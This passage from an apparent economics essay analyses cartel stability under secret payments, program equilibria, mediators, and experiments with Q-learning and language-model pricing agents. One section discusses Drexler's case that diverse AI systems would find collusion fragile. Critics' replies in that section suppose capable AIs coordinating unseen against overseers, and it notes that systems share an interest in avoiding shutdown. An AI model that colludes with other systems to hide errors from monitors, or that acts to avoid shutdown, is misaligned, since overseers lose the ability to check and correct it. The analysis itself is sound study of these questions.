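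No other plan would protect the suppliers' profits. Under Theorem 5, a group that can make secret payments must receive at least as much in total as it could secure if it were a single player. If a plan gave the group less, at some point the group could raise its total by breaking the plan once and use a secret payment to divide the gain so that every member was better off. In the example, the buyer and either supplier can together secure 10, which is all there is to share, so neither supplier can earn anything, however patient the three are.

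The theorem assumes that money can be transferred without loss. If payments are costly to make or hide, a group may increase its total payoff and still be unable to make every member better off.

Ali and Liu also apply the theorems to wages. When wages are public, patient firms and workers can sustain almost any division of what they produce. When only the employer and the employee know a wage, firms and workers can sustain only divisions in the core. Public wages benefit workers if workers are plentiful or if each extra worker adds much less output than the one before, because workers can then collude to earn more than the competitive wage. If workers are scarce, public wages help firms collude to hold pay down.

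### Secret payments among the six firms

In the six-firm market, the scapegoat plan cuts one guilty firm's profit from 1/24 to 1/48 in every later period. If members of a group can pay one another secretly, only the group's total profit matters, so the punishment's effect depends on which firms receive the lost 1/48.

Two firms that cheat together earn a combined 1/9 for one period, compared with 1/12 under the agreement. If the scapegoat's lost profit goes to its accomplice, the pair still earns 1/12 in every later period. The pair gains 1/36 immediately and loses nothing later, so cheating is profitable for both firms at any discount factor below 1, as long as the accomplice compensates the scapegoat.

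If the lost profit goes to the other four firms, the pair earns 1/48 + 1/24 = 1/16 after the breach. It then stays honest if

(1 − δ)/9 + δ/16 ≤ 1/12, that is, δ ≥ 4/7.

If all five other firms share the lost profit equally, including the accomplice, the threshold is 5/8.

The same calculation works for larger groups. When k firms cheat together, their total profit rises by (6 − k)²/576 for one period. If the scapegoat's loss goes entirely to firms outside the group, the group then loses 12/576 in every later period.

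| Firms that cheat together | Lowest δ that deters them if they can pay one another secretly |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4/7 (0.57) |
| 3 | 3/7 (0.43) |
| 4 | 1/4 (0.25) |
| 5 | 1/13 (0.08) |

The threshold is still highest for a lone cheat, at 25/37, or about 0.68. As before, these figures show only whether each breach would be profitable and do not establish a full equilibrium.

A pair may also be unable to afford the compensation. At δ = 0.9, an accomplice that receives the scapegoat's lost profit would have to pay the scapegoat at least 0.174 when they breach, about three times the accomplice's own profit for that period. Ali and Liu put no limit on payments, but a real firm might have to pay in instalments, and the scapegoat would have to trust it to keep paying.

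Secret payments destroy collusion in the supplier example but not necessarily in the six-firm market. The buyer and one supplier can create the whole surplus without anyone else. Two of the six firms depend on a positive market price, and the other four can push it to zero by producing 1/4 each. The total that Theorem 5 guarantees the pair is therefore zero. Ali and Liu do not analyse this market, but their theorem implies that an equal split of the monopoly profit can survive secret payments within any smaller group, if the firms are patient enough. (All six firms would know about payments among all six, so those are not secret in the same sense.)

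This inference requires the outsiders to have enough capacity. If no firm can produce more than 7/24, the output of the most profitable lone cheat, four outsiders can still flood the market against a pair, but a single outsider cannot flood it against a group of five. The five could then secure a total of 0.125, still well below the 0.208 they earn in the cartel. A group becomes hard to punish when it can secure more by itself than the agreement gives it, as the buyer and a supplier can.

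### Agents built from one model

When several firms use agents built from the same model, the agents may have the same goal, or they may only tend to make the same decisions. These two possibilities affect collusion differently.

If two agents both aim to maximise the combined profit of their firms, moving profit from one firm to the other does not affect either agent, so no scapegoat plan can split them. They behave like a pair that can make secret payments, without needing to make any, so the thresholds of the previous section apply. A punishment can still deter them if it reduces their combined profit.

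Agents that run on the same model can still have different objectives in this sense. If two rival firms each instruct a copy to maximise that firm's own profit, the copies' objectives conflict over how to divide the market, and a plan can benefit one at the other's expense. Agents built from different models have identical objectives if one owner instructs them all to maximise the same total.

Correlated decisions can prevent a firm from cheating alone. If all six firms use identical, deterministic programs that receive the same information, they always choose the same output, so no firm can exceed its quota while the others keep to theirs. If each produces q, each earns q(1 − 6q), which is highest at q = 1/12. An agent that takes into account that the others will choose the same output as it does therefore chooses this cartel quota, even if the firms compete only once.

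An agent may instead treat the other agents' outputs as fixed, as standard game theory does. If it expects the others to produce 1/12 each, its best output is 7/24. All six copies then choose 7/24, total output reaches 7/4, and the price falls to zero. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should count its copies' choices as consequences of its own, so a shared model does not guarantee cooperation.

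Correlation can also stabilise a group that cheats on the cartel. Suppose only two of the six firms use copies of the same program, and the other four keep to their quotas. Two ordinary firms could not trust each other to keep to their joint plan of producing 1/6 each, and would earn only 0.049 each. The copies can keep to it and earn 0.056 each, because neither can deviate without the other deviating too. A shared model may therefore stabilise the cartel if all six firms use it, but help break it if only two do.

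In practice, copies receive different instructions and data, and many language models choose partly at random. Their decisions are then correlated but not identical.

### Would many different AI systems collude?

Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in 2022 that collusion among many diverse AI systems would be fragile, so people could use very capable systems without having to trust any one of them. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he applies this argument to "oracles", systems that only answer questions, and says developers can readily avoid collusion among them.

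A false answer goes undetected only if every system that could expose it goes along with it. To make this less likely, developers can use systems with different training and knowledge, and assign some of them to find errors in the others' work. They can also restrict messages between systems, or rerun a system from a saved state to see how it answers under other conditions. Drexler claims only that some arrangements of this kind would prevent collusion.

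Having many systems helps expose collusion most if they decide independently. Suppose each of 20 systems has a 10% chance of exposing a collusive plan. If their decisions are independent, the plan stays hidden with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they are copies that always decide alike, it stays hidden 90% of the time.

Critics replied that systems far more capable than people would recognise what they could all gain by cooperating, and might coordinate in ways their designers had not foreseen, such as predicting one another's choices without exchanging messages. Critics also doubted that developers could keep systems apart once they operate over the internet, or make them truly diverse when they learn from much the same text. Even some who found the argument convincing for large groups doubted that it would hold for two systems in a debate.

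Another part of the dispute is whether developers could give the systems opposed goals. If one system's gain always equalled the other's loss, the two would have nothing to gain by colluding. But if developers could switch both off, and each system would rather keep running, the two share an interest in avoiding shutdown, even if their goals conflict in every other way.

Ali and Liu's results support neither side completely. Different interests make a colluding group easier to split, since a developer can reward one system for exposing the rest. But patient agents with different interests can also sustain collusion by punishing one member of any subgroup that defects. Drexler's case is therefore stronger as an argument that agreements are hard to reach and hide than as a claim that no stable agreement exists.

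### Programs that read one another

The agreements discussed so far depend on future punishments because nobody can commit in advance. Software may offer other ways to commit. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a program that chooses an action after reading the other players' programs.

Consider a prisoner's dilemma that two players face only once. Each gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 6 and the other gets nothing. Suppose that both submit this program:

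*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The programs match, so both players cooperate and get 4. A player who submits a different program faces defection and gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of the game between programs, although defection is always better in the original game.

Tennenholtz extended the idea to any number of players. Each program specifies the action its owner should take if all the programs match, and a list of punishments for each player whose program differs. He proved that such programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least its minmax payoff. In a repeated game, these outcomes require patient players, but here they don't, because the punishment takes place in the same round as the breach. The players also cannot cancel the punishment once the programs are running.

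The proof covers only the case where a single player changes its program. If several players do so together, the programs punish the first of them on the list, and the others may gain.

Exact matching also makes these agreements fragile. Two programs that always behave alike will fail to cooperate if their texts differ at all. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" for this reason in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, which studies programs that run their opponents' programs to see how the opponents act.

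*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simple example. The program cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each may simulate the other simulating it, and so on, but every step has a chance ε of ending the chain with cooperation, which each level then copies, so both programs cooperate. An opponent that always defects gets 6ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 5ε on average. With ε = 0.05 this is 1.25, well below the 4 it would get by cooperating.

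Simulation becomes harder with more players because each program must run several others and the process might never end. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* gives programs that always stop, even with more than two players, and allows players to have private information.

Firms already make simpler conditional commitments. A seller that promises to match any competitor's price removes most of the competitor's reason to undercut it. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites two 1986 papers, one by Kalai and Satterthwaite and one by Salop, which found that such promises can make the monopoly price each seller's best choice whatever the others charge.

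### Mediators that guard against groups

A mediator is a trusted party, possibly a program, that acts for any player who signs up. It announces in advance what it will do for the signers, depending on who signs. It cannot change the payoffs or force anyone to sign. In *Strong mediated equilibrium*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) studied how mediators can make an agreement safe from defection by groups as well as by single players.

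Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Group Dominant Strategies*, illustrate the idea with the same prisoner's dilemma. If both players sign, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one signs, it defects for that player. Signing becomes a third option:

| Player 1's choice | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| Defect | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
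| Sign | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

If both sign, neither gains by changing alone, since cooperating directly would yield 0 and defecting would yield 1. They can't both gain by changing together either, because no outcome gives both more than 4. Both signing is therefore a strong Nash equilibrium, which the original game lacks.

A mediator could do the same for the six-firm cartel. Suppose it sets each firm's output at 1/12 if all six sign, and each signer's output at 1/5 if any firm refuses. If a group of k firms refuses to sign, the others produce (6 − k)/5 in total, and the group can earn at most (k − 1)²/100 in total.

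| Firms that refuse together | Most they can earn in total | Their total profit if all six sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0.160 | 0.208 |
| 6 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

No group can raise its total profit by refusing the mediator, so secret payments among its members would not help. The full cartel therefore holds in a single round. Without a mediator, both collusion and competition in a single round were vulnerable to at least one group. Six programs that read one another's code could follow the same rule.

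However, if one firm refuses to sign, the five signers carry out the threat by flooding the market and earn nothing themselves. A firm that expects another firm to refuse would rather not sign, so Cournot competition with no signers is still a Nash equilibrium. This problem doesn't arise in the prisoner's dilemma, because signing is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the other player does.

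Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz show that a mediator can overcome this in a wide class of games if it can also promise payments. The class includes every finite game in which all players have the same options and players who choose the same option earn the same payoff. The six-firm market qualifies if firms choose from a finite list of outputs. In these games, the mediator can make the outcome that is best for the worst-off player stable against deviation by any group, whatever the players outside the group do. In equilibrium, the mediator never has to make any payments.

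### Verification and secession

Program equilibrium requires each player to know that the code it reads is the code that will run. Tennenholtz assumes a shared computer that compares and runs all the programs. Checking a language-model agent would take more than comparing model files, because its behaviour also depends on its instructions and on any tools it can use. The owner must also be unable to replace the agent after the other players have checked it.

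The information a mediator needs depends on the agreement. In the six-firm example it only has to know who signed, but it must also control everything the signers sell, because a firm could otherwise sign and secretly sell more elsewhere. Other agreements require the mediator to see what the remaining players do before it acts. The mediator in *Group Dominant Strategies* can do this because every player's message passes through it. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz compare mediators with different amounts of information and find that some can make fair, efficient outcomes stable against deviations by groups.

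A subgroup can use the same devices to leave or cheat. Suppose four firms keep to their quotas and the other two appoint their own mediator. The mediator produces 1/6 for each if both sign, and 2/3 for a lone signer, which would push the price to zero. A firm that expects the other to sign does best to sign too, and each then earns 0.056. If each expects the other to refuse, neither signs, and each earns 0.049, as it would without the mediator.

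Whether the subgroup gains depends on what the other firms can see. If all six had used the earlier contract and the mediator noticed that two had not signed, the pair would earn at most 0.005 each. A cartel therefore needs others to see its threats. By contrast, two Cournot competitors that bind themselves to produce less do better if their rivals do not know. They earn 0.023 each, up from 0.020, if the agreement stays secret, but only 0.014 each if the other four learn of it and expand in response.

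The outcome also depends on who commits first. If one firm can prove, before the others sign anything, that it will never join, the threat to flood the market can no longer change its decision. The other five would then earn more by forming their own cartel than by carrying out the threat, and the outsider would earn 1/9.

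## Evidence from pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error

A pricing algorithm that learns by trial and error starts without any agreement, and its owner need not have programmed it to threaten retaliation. If several such algorithms end up charging high prices, they may have learned that cheating brings retaliation, as in a cartel, or they may not have discovered that cheating is profitable. Experimenters cannot tell which from profits alone, so they make one agent cheat and observe how the others respond.

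### The standard experiment

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, designed the experiment on which most later work builds. In the basic version, two firms sell similar but not identical products, each at a cost of 1 per unit, and set their prices simultaneously in every period. Firm i's share of the buyers is

exp(4(2 − pᵢ)) / [exp(4(2 − p₁)) + exp(4(2 − p₂)) + 1],

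where the final 1 represents buyers who buy nothing. A firm that raises its price therefore loses customers gradually, some to its rival and some from the market altogether.

*Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2024) reports that in this market's one-period Nash equilibrium, each firm charges 1.473 and earns 0.223. Joint profit is highest when each charges 1.925 and earns 0.337. We calculate from these figures that a firm undercutting a rival that charges 1.925 does best at about 1.66, earning 0.412 for one period. If cheating led to a permanent return to competition, a firm would keep to the high price as long as its discount factor was at least 0.39. Calvano and colleagues used 0.95, so in theory collusion was easy to sustain.

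Each firm used a Q-learning agent, which chose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period. The agent therefore had to estimate 3,375 values, one for each price in each of 225 possible situations. It usually chose the price with the highest estimated value but sometimes tried one at random (exploration), and it did so less often over time. A run ended when each agent's preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. Runs lasted about a million periods.

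Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by profit gain, where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) reports that the agents typically reached roughly 70%. Calvano and colleagues also found high prices with more than two firms and with unequal costs or demand.

They then forced one agent to cut its price and let both agents follow their learned rules. The rival cut its price too, and after a limited period of punishment both prices gradually returned to their earlier level. This is the main evidence that the agents had learned to collude and were not just slow to learn. The test involves a single deviator, as does the theory of lone cheating.

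Later studies have examined how much the result depends on the experimental design. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025), a review, cites experiments in which Q-learning agents did not collude if they explored enough, and others in which collusion broke down when agents trained in one market were placed in another. The review also finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

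### Faster learners

A million periods would take more than a century at one price change an hour. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) reduced this to about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years, by using soft actor-critic, which trains one neural network to choose prices and another to estimate their long-run value. A neural network needs fewer trials because it adjusts its estimates for similar prices together, whereas a Q-learning agent updates one value at a time and treats neighbouring prices as unrelated.

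Across 100 runs with two firms, profit gains ranged from 10% to 60% and averaged about 30%. To test for collusion, Frick stopped the learning and let prices settle for 50 periods. He then made one agent cheat for a single period by charging the most profitable price given its rival's last price. He compared that agent's profits over 100 periods with what it would have earned without cheating.

Cheating for one period was unprofitable in 36% of these tests. In those cases, the rival typically punished the cheater for one period, and then the two agents matched each other's prices and raised them step by step. In 83% of these cases, cheating was still unprofitable when the agent repeated it for five periods.

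Where cheating was profitable, the gain was usually a few hundredths of a percent or less. But Frick averages the gain over 100 periods, which makes the agents look closer to equilibrium than they may be. If a firm cheated on the full monopoly price and nobody punished it, it would earn 22% more for one period, but the averaged gain would be only 0.22%.

The pass rate alone is also a poor measure of collusion, because the test is informative only when prices are high. A firm that already charges nearly the competitive price has little to gain by changing it, whether or not its rival would punish the change. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, 41% of deviations were unprofitable, a larger share than at the end.

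Other learning methods give different results in the same market. Frick found that proximal policy optimisation, a method also used to fine-tune language models, reached profit gains above 80% within about 5,000 periods. But the agents charged high prices whatever their rival did, so they would not have punished a rival for cheating. Deng and colleagues found this method less prone to collusion than the other neural-network methods they tried. The method alone evidently does not predict the outcome, and its settings may matter as much.

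### High prices without punishment

A pricing agent may end up charging a high price even if it cannot see its rivals and so cannot punish them. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies agents that know only their own past actions and profits. In each round, two such agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which each chooses a high or a low price.

Suppose two pricing agents run the same program with no randomness, so they always change price together. Each finds that the high price earns more than the low one, because it never sees what happens when it alone charges less. Both settle on the high price, although either could gain by undercutting the other. Douglas and colleagues prove that this always happens when both agents use the same deterministic method. They also prove that it never happens in the long run when both use one of a broad class of methods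 that keep choosing some prices at random. If the randomness fades, the outcome depends on chance events early in learning.

The agents' high prices last here only because neither agent tries the profitable deviation while the other's price is high, not because the agents have an agreement to enforce.

In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) studied whether firms would choose pricing software that a rival could exploit, treating the choice as a game. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning agents and sorted the resulting 1,000 pricing policies by how well they colluded with their training partners and how well they did against a rival designed to exploit them. They then matched policies that had not trained together. Each firm could choose from ten combinations of starting policy type and speed of further learning. The matches lasted 10,000 rounds, or about three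 months if prices change every 15 minutes.

When both firms had costs of 1, one equilibrium was for both to choose policies that colluded readily but were easy to exploit, and to let those policies adapt quickly. Neither firm gained by switching from these choices, which produced about 70% of the possible profit gain. In another equilibrium, the firms chose at random among three options and reached about 50%. Yet Luo and colleagues found no evidence of credible threats among the pretrained pairs.

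In this equilibrium, no firm would prefer another of the ten options, but a firm that could design software specifically to exploit its rival might still do better. When one firm had a cost of 0.8 and the other a cost of 1, the low-cost firm chose competitive policies and collusion did not last. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit gain of about 76% even when one firm's cost was twice the other's, but both their firms used the same algorithm with the same settings. When firms can choose their software, the firm with lower costs has less reason to choose cooperative software.

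### Learners that cannot collude

Some learning methods rule out collusion. Nisan and Zerah define a broad class of them, which they call domination-avoiding. A domination-avoiding learner almost never charges a price if another price would have earned the firm more in almost every round so far.

If all firms in a market learn this way, they gradually abandon any price that is always worse than some alternative. In the two-firm market of Calvano and colleagues, a very high price earns less than a somewhat lower one whatever the rival charges, so both firms stop using it. Once that price is gone, the next highest becomes inferior too, and the same process removes prices that are too low. Nisan and Zerah prove that the two firms eventually price within two steps of the competitive level almost all the time (within two cents, if prices are one cent apart).

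This outcome is also hard for a group to improve on. When price steps are very small, almost no price except the competitive one survives the elimination. By the result of Moreno and Wooders described earlier, an outcome is coalition-proof if it is the only one to survive.

Many standard methods are domination-avoiding, including those that learn to avoid prices that have performed poorly on average. A method can remember past prices and still belong to this class. Q-learning does not belong because it also takes future profits into account. A Q-learning agent can learn that a price cut raises profit now but leads to a price war, and so forgo a gain that a domination-avoiding learner would take.

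Low external regret, another common guarantee, is too weak to prevent collusion. A learner has low external regret if, on average, it earns almost as much as it would have by always charging the best single price, given what its rivals did. Nisan and Zerah construct learners that meet this condition and still charge arbitrarily high prices in a market where buyers always buy from one of two firms.

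The protection also requires every firm to use a suitable method. A firm that expects its rivals to use far-sighted learners may earn more by using one itself, so the theorem does not show that competition will lead firms to adopt domination-avoiding software.

### Two meanings of stability

In these experiments, "stable" can mean two things. High prices may resist deviation, so that an agent loses by cheating. They may also persist while the agents keep learning, so that random exploration does not drive the agents away from them for long. The forced deviation test measures resistance to deviation but provides little evidence about persistence, because the experimenter has usually switched off both learning and exploration.

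*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) examines how cooperation persists between two Q-learning agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents remember the previous round and never stop exploring, as firms might prefer in a changing market. They therefore never settle permanently on one strategy, and Meylahn and Schäfer measure how much of the time they cooperate.

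Two strategies show why persistence differs from resistance to deviation. Under grim trigger, an agent cooperates only if both agents cooperated in the last round, so a lone defection ends cooperation permanently. Under win-stay, lose-shift, an agent cooperates if both agents made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. After a lone defection, both agents therefore defect for one round and then cooperate again. Either strategy is an equilibrium when both agents use it, provided the payoffs are suitable and the agents are patient enough.

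If each agent explores 10% of the time by choosing one of its two actions at random, it takes the action it did not intend in 5% of rounds. Two agents that follow grim trigger stop cooperating after any slip, and start again only if both slip in the same round, which has a 1 in 400 chance. Both cooperate in only 2.5% of rounds, compared with 82% for two agents that follow win-stay, lose-shift. In the simulations, grim trigger was almost absent because learning moved the agents away from it.

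An outcome can also persist even when an agent could gain by deviating from it. Unconditional cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent could defect in every round without being punished. But the learners spent a substantial share of their time cooperating unconditionally when the payoff from cheating was only slightly higher than the payoff from mutual cooperation. Their estimates were too imprecise to reliably tell the two payoffs apart.

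Even when cooperation resists deviation, competition may be more persistent. Suppose each agent gets 0.8 if both cooperate and 0.1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and its victim 0. Ignore exploration for the moment. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a defector gains 0.2 now and loses 0.7 in the next round, so cheating does not pay if

0.7δ ≥ 0.2, that is, δ ≥ 0.29.

When both always defect, an agent that cooperates for a round loses 0.1. Meylahn and Schäfer reason that random errors in an agent's estimates are more likely to overturn a small advantage than a large one. On this reasoning, cooperation is more persistent than defection only if

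0.7δ − 0.2 > 0.1, that is, δ > 0.43.

With a discount factor of 0.35, for example, no agent gains by cheating, but mutual defection is better protected against noise. Under the full formula, exploration raises the boundary to about 0.54 with 10% exploration and 0.71 with 20%.

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each. It predicted well whether both agents would defect most of the time, scoring about 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and always making the same guess scores at most 0.5. It scored only 0.6 to 0.7 in predicting whether both would cooperate most of the time. Near the boundary, one agent often cooperated for long periods while the other defected.

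Meylahn and Schäfer's agents can see their rival's last action and take future profits into account, so they can learn to respond to a defection and then forgive it. This explains why the result differs from that of Douglas and colleagues, whose agents never ended up colluding if they kept exploring.

### When two learners out of three cheat

Most of the experiments above have only two sellers, so they cannot test whether a subgroup of two or more firms would break an agreement together. Frick also ran his agents in larger markets. When he went from two firms to three, the average profit gain fell from about 30% to 25%, and the share of deviations that were unprofitable fell from 36% to 30%. With four firms, profit gains were lower still, and the agents needed about 100,000 periods to learn punishments that deterred a sizable share of deviations. However, only one agent cheated at a time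 in his tests, so they do not measure whether these punishments would deter a subgroup either.

To calculate what a pair would gain, suppose three firms with the same costs and demand as before form a cartel. They maximise joint profit at a price of exactly 2, and each earns 0.25. The table compares cheating, where the remaining firms keep their price at 2, with secession, where all firms adjust their prices and any two still together maximise their joint profit.

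| What happens | Price of those who break away | Profit of each | Profit of each other firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm cheats | 1.62 | 0.374 | 0.133 |
| Two firms cheat together | 1.80 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| One firm secedes, and the other two stay together | 1.43 | 0.180 | 0.146 |
| Two firms secede together | 1.54 | 0.146 | 0.180 |
| All three compete | 1.37 | 0.120 | – |

A firm that cheats alone raises its profit by half for one period, while two firms that cheat together gain only about 10% each, and only if both keep to their joint plan. If each chose its own best price, both would charge 1.45 and earn 0.204, less than they earned in the cartel. Joint cheating is therefore a threat mainly when something binds the two firms to their plan, such as a common owner.

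Leaving the full cartel of three is unprofitable for one firm or for two. In the six-firm Cournot market, by contrast, a firm that left the full cartel nearly tripled its profit. The results differ because an outsider produces more when the cartel cuts output in a market where firms choose quantities, but raises its price when the cartel does, though by less, in a market where firms set prices for differentiated products. The three-firm cartel therefore passes the standard test for stability against departures, and its main weakness is secret or sudden price cutting.

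It is less clear how learned punishments would work against a pair of firms that cheat together. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) models the behaviour of Q-learning agents as a simple penal code, a kind of plan that the economist Dilip Abreu introduced. The code specifies a separate punishment for each firm that cheats alone. If several firms cheat at once, the plan continues as though none had. This is harmless when testing for lone cheating, but a pair bound together could cut prices in every period and never be punished.

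A real Q-learning agent will respond in some way to a joint price cut, because its table has an entry for every combination of prices. But the response may not be a useful punishment, because the agent may have had little experience of that situation. With three firms and 15 prices, each agent has to estimate 50,625 values, fifteen times as many as with two firms.

The third firm would also find it hard to punish only one member of the pair. In this market, a price cut takes the same proportion of customers from every rival, so it hurts both cheats equally if they charge the same price. The third firm would need one cheat's help to punish only the other, as in the theory of scapegoat punishments.

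An experimenter could test this by forcing two of three trained agents to charge 1.80 for a period and measuring their later profits and the third agent's response. The experimenter could also study secession by retraining two of the agents to maximise their joint profit while the third continued to learn.

Sivachandran and Paleja offer some evidence that retaliation matters for collusion. They reduced an agent's reward whenever its prices depended on whether its rival had cheated, and collusion fell substantially in both price-setting and quantity-setting markets. But their method also pushes agents towards competitive play in another way, so the fall cannot be attributed entirely to the loss of punishments.

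### Petrol stations in Germany

A 2024 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and co-authors provides evidence from a real market. Bichler and colleagues report that in local markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% when both adopted pricing algorithms, while prices did not change in local monopolies. Frick adds that margins did not change significantly when only one competitor adopted an algorithm.

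If the algorithms had raised margins just by judging drivers' willingness to pay more accurately, a station without rivals should have benefited too. The increase also took a couple of years to develop, which would fit gradual learning. Because these stations changed prices only about once an hour, the increase still took far fewer price changes than in the standard experiment. Frick considers it an open question whether the stations' algorithms learned by random trial and error at all.

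The lone adopter in a two-station market gained nothing, but it had no partner, so this result doesn't show whether partial cartels of algorithms fail. Testing that would take at least three stations, two with algorithms and one without. In the three-firm market above, two colluding firms would each earn 0.146 instead of 0.120, and the outsider would earn 0.180. If petrol stations behaved similarly, margins would rise at all three, and most at the two with algorithms. But the station without one would gain the most profit, because its lower price would bring it more customers.

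Higher margins could come from algorithms that punish price cuts or from algorithms that charge high prices regardless of what their rivals do, and we can't tell which from the margins alone. We would have to see how a station's algorithm responded when its rival suddenly cut its price. To learn about secession, we would need to track the remaining adopters' margins after a station in a larger local market stopped using its algorithm.

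## Evidence from language-model agents that set prices

Unlike a Q-learning agent, a language-model agent can set sensible prices almost at once, because the model has already learned about markets from text and its owner can instruct it in ordinary words. However, it has no table of estimated values that shows how it would respond to another agent cheating, so researchers have to infer this from its prices, from what it writes, or from an experiment.

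### High prices from ordinary instructions

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two language-model agents in the two-firm market of Calvano and colleagues, where the competitive price is 1.47 and a price of 1.92 maximizes joint profit. Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, each agent received a prompt containing its instructions, its cost, a price ceiling, up to 100 periods of market history and its own notes from the previous period. The agent then explained its reasoning, updated its notes and set a price.

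The agents were not told the demand formula or that their rival was a program, and they could not exchange messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation, retaliation or price wars. The agents used GPT-4, the only one of five candidate models that reliably found the best price when it was the only seller.

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices exceeded the competitive level under both versions, but were much higher under the first, where total profit came close to the monopoly level. The agents with the first version also knew that lower prices sell more, since they said so in all 20 trials when asked directly.

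High prices also appeared when demand varied at random and when one firm had a better product. Telling the agents to prefer earlier profit to later, which in theory should weaken collusion, left the average price at about 1.69. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the two-month-old GPT-5.2, using the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79, and profits were 22% above the competitive level, compared with a maximum possible 51%.

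In one variation relevant to stability, one firm used the first version and its rival used the second. The rival charged less and earned more, even though the first firm charged less than it did against a rival that also used the first version. This doesn't prove that a firm would gain by switching to the second version, because that depends on what it would have earned if both had used the first.

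### Signs of punishment

Fish and colleagues searched the agents' written plans to find out why prices stayed high. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then returned to early points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's next price by about 0.04 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount.

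The agents' written plans therefore affect their prices. But an agent may avoid price wars even if its rival would never start one, so this experiment shows that one agent is cautious but doesn't show that the other punishes.

Fish and colleagues looked for evidence of punishment by measuring how closely each agent's price followed its rival's previous price. Under the first version of the instructions, an agent charged about one cent less for every ten cents its rival had cut. Under the second, it charged about a fifth of a cent less. They interpreted this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments.

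However, a firm that cares only about current profit also lowers its price after a rival does, because its own most profitable price has fallen. According to Tran and Yu's *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), such a firm in this market would match 29% to 44% of a rival's price cut, so the response that Fish and colleagues measured is weaker than ordinary competition would produce. Tran and Yu also found a positive correlation between an agent's price and its rival's previous price among agents that were told only the current period counted and so had no reason to punish a rival. Such a correlation therefore cannot establish that cheating would be unprofitable, and Fish and colleagues did not test this directly by forcing an agent to cheat.

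### When the sellers differ

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, by Jussi Keppo and his co-authors, examines how differences between sellers affect high prices. Most of the agents ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters. The experiments used the same demand formula, with a discount factor of 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for short-sighted ones. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. A run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of one another for 100 consecutive rounds.

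| Pair of sellers | Average price | Rise over the competitive price | Rounds until the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| One sees its rival's past prices, one does not | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| A 32-billion and a 14-billion-parameter model | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Language model and Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 (lower price only) | 2% | Never met the condition |
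| Language model and Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 (lower price only) | 8% | Never met the condition |

The predictions about patience and data came from a model with permanent punishment. Let D be the profit from cheating, C the profit from colluding and N the competitive profit, and suppose the rival notices a cheat with probability ρ. A seller then stays honest if

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N)).

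At the monopoly price in this market, D is 0.412 for the most profitable cheat, C is 0.337 and N is 0.223. With a discount factor of 0.95, we calculate that a 4% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. Poor data should therefore break the agreement only if a seller can barely observe its rival's prices. The experiment tested roughly this case, since the seller with less data saw none of its rival's prices. In the run described in most detail, that seller kept its price at 1.60. Its rival first tested whether it would follow a price increase, then undercut it by settling at 1.55.

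Unequal patience weakened collusion, as the theory predicts, but by less than it predicts. No future punishment can deter a seller that gives the future no weight, so collusion should have failed completely, yet prices were still 10% above the competitive level. In one run, the short-sighted agent charged about 1.60 while its rival charged 1.65, although it would have earned about 1% more by charging 1.55. The remaining price rise seems to come more from imprecise profit-seeking than from any threat of punishment.

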